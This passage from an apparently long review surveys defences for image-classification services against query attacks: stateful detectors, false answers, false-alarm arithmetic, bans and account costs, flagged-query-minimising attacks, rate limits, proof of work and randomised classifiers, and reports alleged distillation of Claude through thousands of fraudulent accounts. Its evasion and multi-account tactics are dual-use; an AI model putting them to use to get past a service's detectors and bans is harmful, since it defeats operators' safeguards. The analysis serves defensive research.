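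Their formal version of the argument has a gap. It rewards the attacker for every query the service does not flag, but a service that gives false answers doesn't tell the attacker which queries it has flagged. An attacker could also earn the full reward by sending unrelated photographs, which would never produce an adversarial example. In the experiments, the team mostly rewarded progress towards the original picture, which the attacker can estimate from the service's answers.

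The test of this argument used CIFAR-10 and 100 targeted attacks, each limited to 5,000 queries. Each attack started from a picture of the target class, at an average L2 distance of 20 from the original, and succeeded if it reduced that distance to 3. Spread evenly over a picture, an L2 distance of 3 changes each colour value by about 14 of the 255 brightness steps.

The table gives the success rates of two label-only attacks. BAGS is a refined version of the Boundary Attack. "Learned" means that reinforcement learning had adjusted the attack to the defence in use.

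| Defence | Attack | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, adversarially trained model | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| None | Learned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight | Standard | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| Blacklight | OARS | 50% | 72% | 1% |
| Blacklight | Learned | 78% | 79% | 98% |
| False answers, fixed radius | Standard | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| False answers, fixed radius | Learned | 85% | 86% | 93% |
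| False answers, trained and then frozen | Learned | 2% | 1% | 30% |
| False answers, still learning | Still learning | 1–23% | 1–12% | 0–5% |

HopSkipJump succeeded only 7% of the time against a fixed radius, but 85% of the time once the attack had learned to adapt to it. BAGS with standard settings succeeded only 5% of the time even against a model with no defence, and learning better settings raised this to 100%. Testing a defence only against standard BAGS would therefore make the defence look effective even if it did nothing.

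In theory, an attack should do better against a frozen defence than against one that keeps learning. BAGS did, with 30% against the frozen defence and 0% to 5% against the learning one. HopSkipJump did the opposite, with 2% against the frozen defence and up to 23% against the learning one. An attacker can always learn the best reply to a fixed defence, but even that reply may work poorly. A defence that keeps learning can also learn a poor strategy, because its opponent changes while it learns and the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply. The ends of each range in the last row are the best outcomes the team found for the attack and for the defence, so they show how much the result depends on the course of training.

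OARS was at a disadvantage in these tests because it was designed to exploit refusals, and Blacklight was set up to give unhelpful answers instead. This may partly explain why OARS succeeded only 50% of the time against Blacklight here but almost 100% of the time in the tests by Feng and colleagues. OARS combined with HopSkipJump also succeeded 50% of the time against the learned defence when the service had trained against other attacks. After the service retrained against OARS, the rate fell to 5%. The operators of a real service don't know which attack is coming, so the 50% may be the better guide to how the learned defence would perform in practice.

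Adversarial training made little difference to success rates on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump still succeeded 100% of the time when there was no other defence, and OARS did better against the hardened model than against the ordinary one. (For learned attacks on a hardened model behind Blacklight, the paper prints identical figures for HopSkipJump and BAGS, so the 79% in the table may be a copying error.) Part of the benefit doesn't show in the success rates because the distortion limit of 3 is generous. After 5,000 queries, the average distortion was 0.41 on the ordinary model and 0.75 on the hardened one, almost twice as much. On handwritten digits, with the same limit, adversarial training reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 73% to 30%.

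### How far these results apply to a real service

In the main tests, where half of all queries belonged to an attack, false answers reduced accuracy for honest customers by at most about 0.3 percentage points, from 91.69%. When the team ran two of their trained defences with no attack traffic, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than the undefended model's, so roughly one honest query in a hundred got a wrong answer that would otherwise have been right. Unlike a customer who is refused an answer, one who gets a false label doesn't know that something has happened. The team suggest retraining the defence for the share of attacks that a service actually faces, but if that share is tiny, the defence will have few examples to learn from.

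The honest queries were test pictures with some noise added. None came from a camera, though camera queries caused Blacklight the most trouble. Only one attack ran at a time, which suits a defence that follows the last hostile query. With several attacks in progress, the sphere would have to jump between them. The team believe their way of storing queries could be extended to handle this, but did not test it. The pictures were also small, at most 32 by 32 pixels.

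The limit of 5,000 queries applies only to the final attacks, not to the many earlier ones in which the attacker practised on the defence. A live service might have detected those earlier attacks. Training the service also requires examples labelled as attacks, which a real service may not have.

### Adding the time pattern of the scores

A security camera and an attacker each send many similar pictures, but the attacker chooses each one in response to the service's earlier answers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* uses this difference to reduce false alarms. Its first stage looks for similar pictures across all queries, much as Blacklight does. It uses a looser test, and adds some secret randomness to the rounding to make the test harder for an attacker to learn. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, the second stage examines the model's scores for them. The service can do this even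 if customers see only labels, because it always has the scores.

The second stage takes the label of the first picture in the group and follows its score from query to query. During an attack the score tends to drift, for example from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.86 and 0.80, as the attacker approaches the boundary. For a camera, the team expect it to vary without any such pattern. They use a standard statistical check, the Ljung–Box test, which computes

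Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² ÷ (n − k).

Here n is the number of scores, and rₖ is the correlation between each score and the one k queries earlier. The sum runs over several values of k. If Q is larger than chance would explain, the scores depend on earlier ones, and the service flags the group.

In the test with 100 sequences of each kind, this detector flagged all the attacks and none of the 300 harmless sequences, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It did much better than either version of Blacklight. However, the assumption about cameras will not always hold. If a car slowly approaches a camera, or the light fades in the evening, the score for "car" will drift as steadily as it does in an attack.

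The evidence about adaptive attackers is also limited. The team tested OARS on 20 pictures from each collection and only against the first stage, where it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. They did not test attackers who try to hide the time pattern, or attacks as short as DPAttack. On ImageNet their detector needed an average of up to about 45 queries to identify an attack, and DPAttack fooled ResNet-50, the same type of network, on 55% of pictures within 50 queries.

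### False alarms when attacks are rare

The paper's headline figures are a true-positive rate of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.06. They come from a different test, in which the team mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with ordinary photographs and camera frames. The 0.06 is the average over five attacks on ImageNet, where the false-positive rate for a single attack was as high as 0.09. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was zero.

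These rates count queries, not sequences or customers. To see what they would mean for a service, let a be the share of queries that belong to attacks, t the true-positive rate and f the share of honest queries that raise an alarm. Then

false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − a) ÷ (t × a).

Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an attack. With t = 1 and f = 0.06, the formula gives 0.06 × 0.9999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 600 false alarms for each correct one. Out of a million queries, the service would correctly flag all 100 attack queries and wrongly flag about 60,000 others, so fewer than two alarms in a thousand would be right. The detector is as accurate as it was in the laboratory, but most alarms are false because honest queries are so much more common than attack queries.

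The paper defines its false-positive rate in one passage as the share of honest queries that the detector flags, which is the meaning used above, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are honest. The true figure is therefore uncertain. If the second definition is right, and the team mixed all 20 attacks into one stream of 7,000 honest queries, the detector flagged only about 0.9% of the honest ones. That would still mean about 90 false alarms per true alarm.

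By the same arithmetic, the 0.1% threshold that Chen and colleagues chose would give about 10 false alarms for each attack query, if every attack query raised an alarm. The defence that gives false answers would mislead honest customers about 70 to 120 times for each attack query. These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because each team used different honest queries and only one of the three included cameras.

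A service could reduce the problem of false alarms by acting only on repeated alarms, since an attack sets off many in a row. This works well if false alarms are scattered at random among customers, but Blacklight's results with cameras suggest that the same few customers set them off repeatedly, as an attacker would. The service could exempt customers known to use cameras, but an attacker might then claim to have one.

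Counted by whole sequences, the two-stage detector raised no false alarms on 300 harmless ones, but a test of that size cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. If one sequence in 10,000 were an attack, a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms per attack. Showing that false alarms were no more common than attacks at that attack rate would have required about 30,000 harmless sequences with no false alarms.

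## How do bans, accounts and prices change the attacker's choices?

A service that detects an attack can close the account, but the attacker can open another one and carry on. Whether the attack is still worthwhile depends on what queries and accounts cost. For an attack of Q queries,

cost = Q × price per call + (Q ÷ B) × price per account,

where B is the number of queries an account can send before the service bans it, and Q ÷ B is rounded up to a whole number of accounts.

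Suppose a service charges $1.50 per 1,000 queries and an attacker needs 10,000, which cost $15. If the service bans each account after 50 queries, the attacker needs 200 accounts, and at $1 each they raise the total to $215. These prices are assumptions, and the total excludes the attacker's time. An attacker who expects to succeed half the time would pay $215 only if success were worth more than $430.

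Each query in this example costs the attacker 0.15 cents in fees and 2 cents in accounts. Doubling the fee would add only $15 to the attacker's bill, but it would double every honest customer's bill. If every new account came with 1,000 free queries, an attacker who lost each account after 50 queries would pay no fees at all.

Bans do little against short attacks. A typical successful DPAttack on a commercial service takes about 20 queries, so it would require one account and 3 cents in fees.

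### What wrongful bans cost the service

A service can ban sooner, but it will lose more honest customers. Suppose its detector performs like the one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, with one alarm per 50 attack queries and random false alarms on 0.1% of honest pictures. Suppose also that the service has 1,000 honest customers who each send 1,000 pictures and are each worth $100 to it. The table shows what happens if the service bans an account at its first, third or fifth alarm.

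| Ban at | Accounts needed for 10,000 queries | Attacker's bill | Honest customers banned | Loss to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 200 | $215 | 632 | $63,200 |
| Third alarm | 67 | $82 | 80 | $8,000 |
| Fifth alarm | 40 | $55 | about 4 | about $400 |

Banning an account at the fifth alarm instead of the first saves the attacker $160 and the service almost $63,000. If the service banned at the first alarm, it would lose that money even if nobody attacked it. With these numbers, an immediate ban makes sense only if it prevents a great deal of harm elsewhere.

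Waiting helps customers with fixed cameras less, because they may set off alarms repeatedly. The service could let banned customers appeal, which would reduce the loss per customer. But it would have to pay staff to read the appeals, and attackers could appeal too.

### A game played over several accounts

An attacker can also make some accounts behave innocently while others attack. Sun, Alpcan and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service*, model this as a game with several stages. The attacker has prepared a number of accounts beforehand, and each stage has three steps:

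1. For each open account, the attacker chooses one of five ways to send the queries of a HopSkipJump attack, or imitates an ordinary customer.
2. A detector reports whether the account looks hostile.
3. The service sees the report and either bans the account or waits.

The game ends when the service has banned all the attacker's accounts, or after a maximum number of stages.

Sun's team represent the detector as a chance move, like the roll of a die, rather than as a player, because it makes mistakes but has no aims. If the detector detects a certain query pattern 90% of the time, the game branches into "alarm" with 90% probability and "no alarm" with 10%. The team measured the real probabilities, including those of false alarms, on a small test service they built. After an alarm, the service cannot tell whether the account is really attacking, so it has to use the same strategy in both cases.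 Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable situations an information set.

The team approximated a Nash equilibrium using Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. A computer plays both sides of the game many times. At each decision, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, meaning how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. If the regret is 30 for banning after an alarm and 10 for waiting, the service bans with probability 30/40, or 75%. "Monte Carlo" means that each round samples some of the possible events instead of working through them all.

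In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. Sun and colleagues do not state their payoffs. If the payoffs include a penalty for wrongful bans, the game is probably not zero-sum and this guarantee does not apply.

Their detector is a neural network whose inputs are processor and memory use, system calls, user logs, and the size and timing of data packets. It does not compare pictures. The team compared their defence with the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner and with two detectors for floods of traffic. The table gives the number of accounts each one banned within a fixed period.

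| Query pattern | Picture comparison | Traffic detector (random forest) | Traffic detector (neural network) | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 754 | 1,635 | 1,635 | 1,633 |
| Goldeneye | 203 | 1,124 | 1,138 | 1,361 |
| Rudy | 43 | 898 | 912 | 954 |
| Slowloris | 8 | 290 | 297 | 1,246 |
| Slowhttp | 12 | 295 | 299 | 958 |
| Sum | 1,020 | 4,242 | 4,281 | 6,152 |

The paper states that an attacker needed 6,152 accounts against the new defence and 1,020 against picture comparison. Both figures are sums over five query patterns, so neither is the number of accounts needed for one successful attack. The team counted bans but did not report how many adversarial examples the attacker found before losing the accounts.

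At full strength, the new defence did no better than the traffic detectors. Its advantage comes mostly from the last two patterns, which are stealthier. All five patterns come from recordings of denial-of-service attacks, which aim to overload a server. Someone looking for an adversarial example doesn't need to overload the server and could send queries at the pace of an ordinary customer. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the detector from that of the banning strategy. The paper gives no rate of wrongful bans, so we can't weigh the extra bans against the customers the service might lose.

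### When only some queries are costly

So far every query has counted equally towards a ban. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for a website that filters forbidden content. Someone can upload hundreds of holiday photographs without trouble, but the website may suspend an account after a few uploads that its filter rejects. They call a query "flagged" if the model assigns it to the forbidden class, whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and propose that attackers should minimise

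cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. This describes the website better than the company that sells it the filter, since that company expects its customers to send forbidden pictures.

Label-only attacks normally make many flagged queries because they work close to the decision boundary. A binary search for the boundary lands on the flagged side about half the time. Debenedetti's team replaced it with a search based on the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. A broken egg corresponds to a flagged query, and someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

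Suppose there are 100 steps between a picture that passes the filter and the forbidden original. A binary search for the point where the filter starts flagging takes about seven queries, roughly half of them flagged. An attacker who starts from the picture that passes and moves one step at a time may need 100 queries, but only the last is flagged. If the attacker instead moves ten steps at a time until a query is flagged, then returns to the last picture that passed and moves one step at a time, the search takes at most about 20 queries, two of them flagged.

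The table shows the effect on ResNet-50, with each picture's original label treated as the forbidden class. It gives the median number of queries needed to reach the stated size of change. The totals for the redesigned attacks are calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| SignOpt | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
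| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT, redesigned | L2 of 10 | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| RayS | L∞ of 8 brightness steps | 328 | 244 |
| RayS, redesigned | L∞ of 8 brightness steps | about 390 | 103 |

Counting only flagged queries changes which attack is worth improving, although the original attacks still rank in the same order. OPT, an older method, is the slowest of the four L2 attacks because it measures the distance to the boundary in many directions, but the one-step-at-a-time search can make each measurement with a single flagged query. HopSkipJump and SignOpt instead test whether random changes cross the boundary, and about half of those queries are flagged however the attacker arranges them. The redesigned OPT therefore needs fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump.

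It may also cost less than HopSkipJump, but this is less certain. It saves 267 flagged queries but makes about 1.7 million additional queries, so it lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs over 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. The redesigned RayS is a much safer choice because it lowers the total cost once a flagged query costs about one and a half times as much as an ordinary one.

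The team also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps, which was noticeable. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. If a website closed accounts after seven violations, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. The seven-violation limit comes from Facebook's rules, but under those rules the seventh violation led only to a one-day restriction, so a patient attacker could manage with fewer accounts.

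An attacker can need more accounts for ordinary queries than for flagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers a platform that suspends an account after 10 violations and allows each account 2,400 posts a day. According to the paper, a redesigned attack can make a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the ordinary ones would need about 400 if the attacker opened a new account at every daily limit. Debenedetti's ImageNet figures for the redesigned HopSkipJump give a ratio of about 185,000 ordinary queries per 100 flagged ones, and those ordinary queries would still need 77 accounts.

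Salmani's team adjust the search to the ratio of the two costs. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the attacker moves 1/(c + 1) of the remaining distance away from the picture that passes and tests that point. This is a binary search when c is 1 and becomes the one-step-at-a-time search when c is very large. At c = 1,000, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as theirs. They also shift HopSkipJump's random tests further into the region that passes the filter, and give more weight to the tests that are still flagged.

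Neither team's cost formula includes a detector that looks for near-copies. The redesigned attacks avoid flagged queries by sending many more slightly different versions of the same picture, so such a detector would have many near-copies to find.

### Do rate limits stop query attacks?

Fenaux and colleagues write that "black-box attacks can be countered mainly by proper query rate limiting". They offer no evidence for this claim and use it mainly to explain why they study transfer attacks instead.

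A rate limit forces an attacker who needs many queries to wait longer or use more accounts. If a service allows 100 queries per account per day, an attack of 10,000 queries takes 100 days with one account or one day with 100 accounts, which would cost $100 at the assumed price of $1 per account. The limit is a serious obstacle to attacks that need the most queries. The adversarial examples that Ilyas's team made to withstand rotation took 3.78 million queries each, so making one in a day would require 37,800 accounts.

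An attack of 20 queries fits within the daily limit of a single account. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop a website that needs to check 10,000 uploads a day. The provider could give established customers a higher limit, but their accounts would be worth more to an attacker.

Some hybrid attacks aim to succeed with only a few queries. BASES, which *RobustBlack* describes, uses the target's answers to adjust how much weight it gives each of several substitute models. *TransferBench* objects that researchers have tested such attacks under overly optimistic conditions, without considering robust targets or whether the queries were needed. This is a good reason to doubt the reported success rates, but it doesn't support rate limits, which won't stop the attacks if the queries are unnecessary.

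The claim by Fenaux and colleagues therefore holds only for long attacks by people who cannot get many accounts cheaply.

### How many accounts can an attacker get?

The best recent evidence on how many accounts an attacker can obtain comes from language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says they wanted to train their own models on the answers. This is extraction rather than evasion with adversarial examples.

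Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

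If Anthropic's figures are right, the 200 accounts in the example above are about 1% of what a single reseller operated, so accounts are available in very large numbers. Some attackers may not be able to afford them, though. Anthropic doesn't say what the accounts cost, and an AI company can pay more than someone trying to get one picture past a filter.

An attacker can also spread extraction across accounts more easily than evasion, because extraction can use different queries from each account. For evasion, the attacker has to keep querying versions of the same picture, and the service can detect this if it keeps a shared record for all accounts.

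A service can also look for links between accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. If a service closes ten linked accounts whenever it detects one, and the attacker has not yet used the other nine, the attacker loses ten accounts per ban instead of one. The bill for 10,000 queries would rise from $215 to $2,015. Wrongful bans would become more expensive in the same way, for example if the linked accounts belonged to different departments of one honest company.

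### Identity checks and proof of work

Identity checks raise the price of each account. If a check raised it from $1 to $20, the attack with 10,000 queries would cost $4,015 instead of $215. An attack with 20 queries would cost about $20, which may still be cheap compared with what the attacker stands to gain.

Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It has not reported how well this worked. Resellers are an obvious weakness, because the person who passes the check is not the one who sends the queries. Honest customers also have to hand over personal information and wait for approval.

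A service can instead require customers to do extra computation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make customers solve a puzzle before they can read the model's answers. The service sends a string, and the customer's computer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the work. The service can check the solution by computing a single hash.

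To spare honest customers, the service makes the puzzles harder for accounts whose queries reveal more about its training data. To estimate how much each query reveals, it trains 50 or 250 separate models on its data and has them vote on the answer. The more they disagree, the more the service assumes the answer reveals. It adds up these estimates for each account and compares the total with that of a typical honest customer after the same number of queries. With the team's settings, the time needed to solve a puzzle doubles for about every 93 points above the typical total.

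The table shows the total time in seconds, without and with the puzzles, for an honest customer and three attackers who want to copy the model.

| Who sends the queries | Pictures they use | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | Like the training data | 74 → 84 | 148 → 182 |
| Knockoff attack | Unrelated pictures | 74 → 21,283 | 148 → 23,921 |
| Papernot's method | A few like the training data, plus altered copies | 74 → 91 | 148 → 200 |
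| MixMatch attack | Like the training data | 59 → 67 | 132 → 163 |

The puzzles greatly slow down an attacker who has only unrelated pictures, although 21,283 seconds is still less than six hours. They hardly affect an attacker who has suitable pictures. The row for Papernot's method matters most for evasion, because the method builds substitutes for that purpose. On digits, the puzzles added only 24% to its running time, and the substitute reached 81.4% accuracy, about the same as the one that fooled MetaMind's classifier. On photographs of house numbers, the puzzles made the method take almost eight times as long, and the substitute was only 26.0% accurate.

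The honest customers in these tests sent pictures from the same source as the training data. A real customer with unusual pictures could look like a Knockoff attacker and face the same delays. An attacker can also keep each account's total low by using many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately in that case, but they left this for future work.

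They did not test attacks that search for an adversarial example directly. Such attacks send many pictures near the decision boundary, where the voting models probably disagree, so the puzzles might quickly become harder. But even hard puzzles may not matter much to an attacker who makes only 20 queries. If each puzzle took a full minute, the attacker would be delayed by 20 minutes, while an honest customer who faced the same puzzles for 10,000 pictures would need to run a computer for a week.

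## Does it pay the defender to randomise or to keep its defence secret?

Bans and fees make queries more expensive, but what an attacker learns from the queries stays useful as long as the service runs the same model. A weakness found through one account can be exploited through another. A service can try to prevent this reuse by choosing at random among several models or by keeping its defences secret.

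### What a random choice changes

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a near-copy from the classifier's answers. The attacker's task is easier because at least one classifier, the defender's own, fits those answers perfectly, while the defender may have no classifier that fits the true labels perfectly. The theorem guarantees that the copy agrees with the original on ordinary inputs, but not on altered ones.

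An attack designed for one classifier can fail against another. In the toy example, raising the left-hand pixels by 4 and lowering the right-hand ones by 4 changes the dog picture's score from −10 to +6, which means "cat". Suppose the service also has a classifier with the signs reversed, which adds the right-hand pixels, subtracts the left-hand ones and then subtracts 20. It also scores the original dog picture −10, but the attack lowers that score to −26. The two scores always add up to −20, so no change to the picture can make both positive. If the service tosses a coin to choose a classifier for each query, no attack on this picture works more than half the time.

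Choosing a defence by coin toss is weak protection against an attacker who can try again. If each toss gives the attacker a 50% chance and every upload gets a new toss, submitting the same picture five times gives a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. Fixing the toss for each picture would help little, because the attacker could submit slightly altered copies, and each would get a new toss. Randomising helps most when a failed attempt carries a heavy penalty or the attacker has only one attempt.

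### How different must the classifiers be?

Vorobeychik and Li's model has two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The service uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise. An attack aimed at one classifier always works if the service draws that one, and works with probability 1 − Δ if it draws the other. The success rates are therefore

attack on the first: p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

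attack on the second: (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ).

The attacker chooses the option with the higher chance of success, so the service does best to make the two chances equal by setting p = 1/2, even if one classifier is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Randomising between accurate classifiers therefore gives little protection, because they resemble each other. In tests with spam filters trained on Enron emails, randomising made the filters harder to copy, but this advantage faded with more training data.

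The 95% may be too pessimistic, because the model measures disagreement on ordinary inputs. Failed transfer attacks show that two networks can agree on most ordinary pictures and still disagree on many altered ones. But the model also assumes that the attacker targets one classifier at a time. As Vorobeychik and Li point out, an attacker who finds an input that fools both succeeds every time, whatever the value of p.

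Against indiscriminate attacks, unlike targeted ones, the service should usually use its more accurate classifier rather than randomise. Indiscriminate attacks affect many inputs without much regard to how each classifier treats them. Suppose such an attack causes errors on 30% of inputs whichever classifier the service uses, and the two classifiers are wrong on 5% and 10% of the rest. Using the better one alone gives an error rate of 33.5%, while picking one at random with equal probability gives 35.25%. An attacker who wants to get a particular picture past a filter is much closer to the targeted case.

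### Does the game have an equilibrium?

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether the game between defender and attacker has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. The defender chooses from a very broad family of two-class classifiers. The attacker knows the classifier and can move each input by up to ε.

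If attacks carry no penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist for a trivial reason. The attacker pushes every input towards the decision boundary, including those that cannot cross it, and the defender cannot do better by moving the boundary. Pinot's team therefore gave the attacker a small penalty, based either on the share of inputs altered or on the average size of the changes, and proved that no pure equilibrium exists under either penalty.

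If the attacker is penalised for each input it alters, it leaves alone every input that it cannot move across the boundary. On the "dog" side, it moves all the dogs in a strip next to the boundary across. The few inputs left in the strip are cats that the classifier had mistaken for dogs. The defender's best reply is to label the strip "cat", and the old attack is then no longer the best one. The proof assumes that cats and dogs can both occur anywhere, even if only rarely.

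Pinot and colleagues also proved that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier. In this mixture, the service usually uses the original classifier and otherwise uses the best reply to the attack on it. If a wrong answer is worth 1 to the attacker and each altered input carries a penalty of 0.1, the proof requires the service to use the original more than 90% of the time. The team present this penalty as a way to represent a limit on queries, but it depends on how many inputs the attacker alters, so an attacker who sends 1,000 queries to alter one picture receives the same penalty as one who alters it without sending any.

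The paper left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides can randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) answered this for a game without the attacker's penalty. In its example, inputs lie on a number line. Half are dogs at 0, and the other half are cats, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier labels only inputs below −½ "cat", and the other labels only those above +½ "cat". Each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs when there is no attack and all of them when there is.

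Tossing a coin between the two classifiers reduces the error rate under attack to 75%, because the attacker has to move each dog either left or right and so can fool only one of them. The attacker's best strategy is to choose the direction at random too, since the service could exploit a predictable choice. However, a classifier that labels everything "dog" would be wrong only 50% of the time under attack, so the coin toss is an equilibrium only if the service has to choose between the original two.

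The general theorem says that

min over mixtures of max over attacks = max over attacks of min over mixtures,

where both sides of the equation refer to the average loss. On the left, the attacker knows the service's probabilities and replies to them. On the right, the attacker commits first. Since the two are equal, knowing the probabilities gives the attacker no advantage over a defender who has chosen them well. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a technical continuity condition, which the ordinary count of wrong answers satisfies for neural networks. Under these conditions, equilibria exist to any desired precision, and an exact one exists if the service chooses among finitely many classifiers.

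This is consistent with Pinot's result, which concerns players who can't randomise. But it doesn't give a service a way to find its mixture. Meunier and colleagues note that even calculating the attacker's best reply is usually computationally intractable.

### Attacks that take the random draw into account

An attacker can look for a single change that works under most of the possible draws. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and adding blank borders at random to fill a frame of 331 by 331. It reported that attacks which improve a picture over many steps had almost no effect on the defended models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past this defence by solving

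max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(fᵣ(x + δ), y) ],

where r is the random size and position, fᵣ is the model with that draw, and E is the average over draws. All the resized pictures go through the same network, so a change that fools it at one size often fools it at others. Averaging keeps these changes and cancels those that depend on one particular draw, much as it removes noise from scores.

Pinot's team tested their own defence against attacks of this kind. Their mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. The attacker knew these probabilities and could calculate the average over the two networks exactly. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the mixture classified 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The mixture was less accurate on unaltered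 pictures, at 80% compared with 83%.

The 55% did not hold up against a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that following the average slope can miss adversarial examples even when the attacker calculates the slope exactly. Suppose the service tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers. Moving a picture 1 unit north fools the first, moving it 1 unit east fools the second, and the attacker can move it at most 1.2 units, measured in a straight line. The average slope points north-east. Moving the picture 1.2 units that way takes it only about 0.85 units north and 0.85 units east, so it fools neither classifier. Moving it straight north would have fooled the first classifier, so the attack would have worked half the time.

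Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers in a mixture one at a time. For each, it adjusts the change to the input to help fool that classifier, and keeps the adjustment unless it raises the mixture's average accuracy. They tried ARC on mixtures built by Pinot's method with five network architectures. In every case, the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network.

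Dbouk and Shanbhag thus refuted the measurement but not Pinot's theorem, which assumes that the second classifier is an exact best reply to the best attack, whereas a trained network only approximates one. Meunier's team reported a much smaller gain over adversarial training, just over one percentage point, from mixtures that took four to twelve times as long to train. The team also relied on gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, so this gain still needs testing with an attack like ARC.

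### Can training find the equilibrium?

Adversarial training resembles a game in which the attacker and the defender take turns making their best reply to each other. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this process can fail to settle, even for a linear classifier.

Suppose one feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 2. If the classifier labels high values "cat", the attacker lowers the cats' average to −1 and raises the dogs' to +1. The defender then fits a new classifier, which labels high values "dog". The attacker now shifts the feature the other way, to +3 for cats and −3 for dogs, and the defender reverses the labels again. Dalvi's spammer and filter repeated a similar cycle.

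The game does have a pure equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores every feature that the attacker can reverse in this way. Pinot's team proved that their game had none. This one does because its attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs and alters them even when doing so achieves nothing. Whether the service needs to randomise can therefore depend on whether the attacker faces a small penalty.

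Balcan and colleagues showed that alternating best replies fail to converge when there are enough reversible features and the training penalises large weights strongly enough. They avoided the problem by minimising a loss that includes the formula for the worst attack, which produced a robust classifier. No such formula exists for a neural network. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that theoretical work on these equilibria has relied on toy models, so it is unclear how closely the training of real networks follows the same pattern.

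*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) takes a more practical approach by restricting each side to a list of known attacks or defences. This makes the contest a finite zero-sum game that a computer can solve by linear programming. The solution accounts only for the attacks and defences on those lists, so a mixture calculated before ARC existed would not have been designed to guard against it. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) also uses a small set of choices and gives conditions under which a game about deploying a countermeasure has a unique mixed equilibrium.

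### Should a service say whether its model is defended?

Fenaux and colleagues built a finite game to measure how much a service loses by disclosing its defence. The service chooses between a defended model and an ordinary one, and a transfer attacker chooses between a defended and an ordinary substitute. They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 public models, 18 of them as substitutes and the rest as targets.

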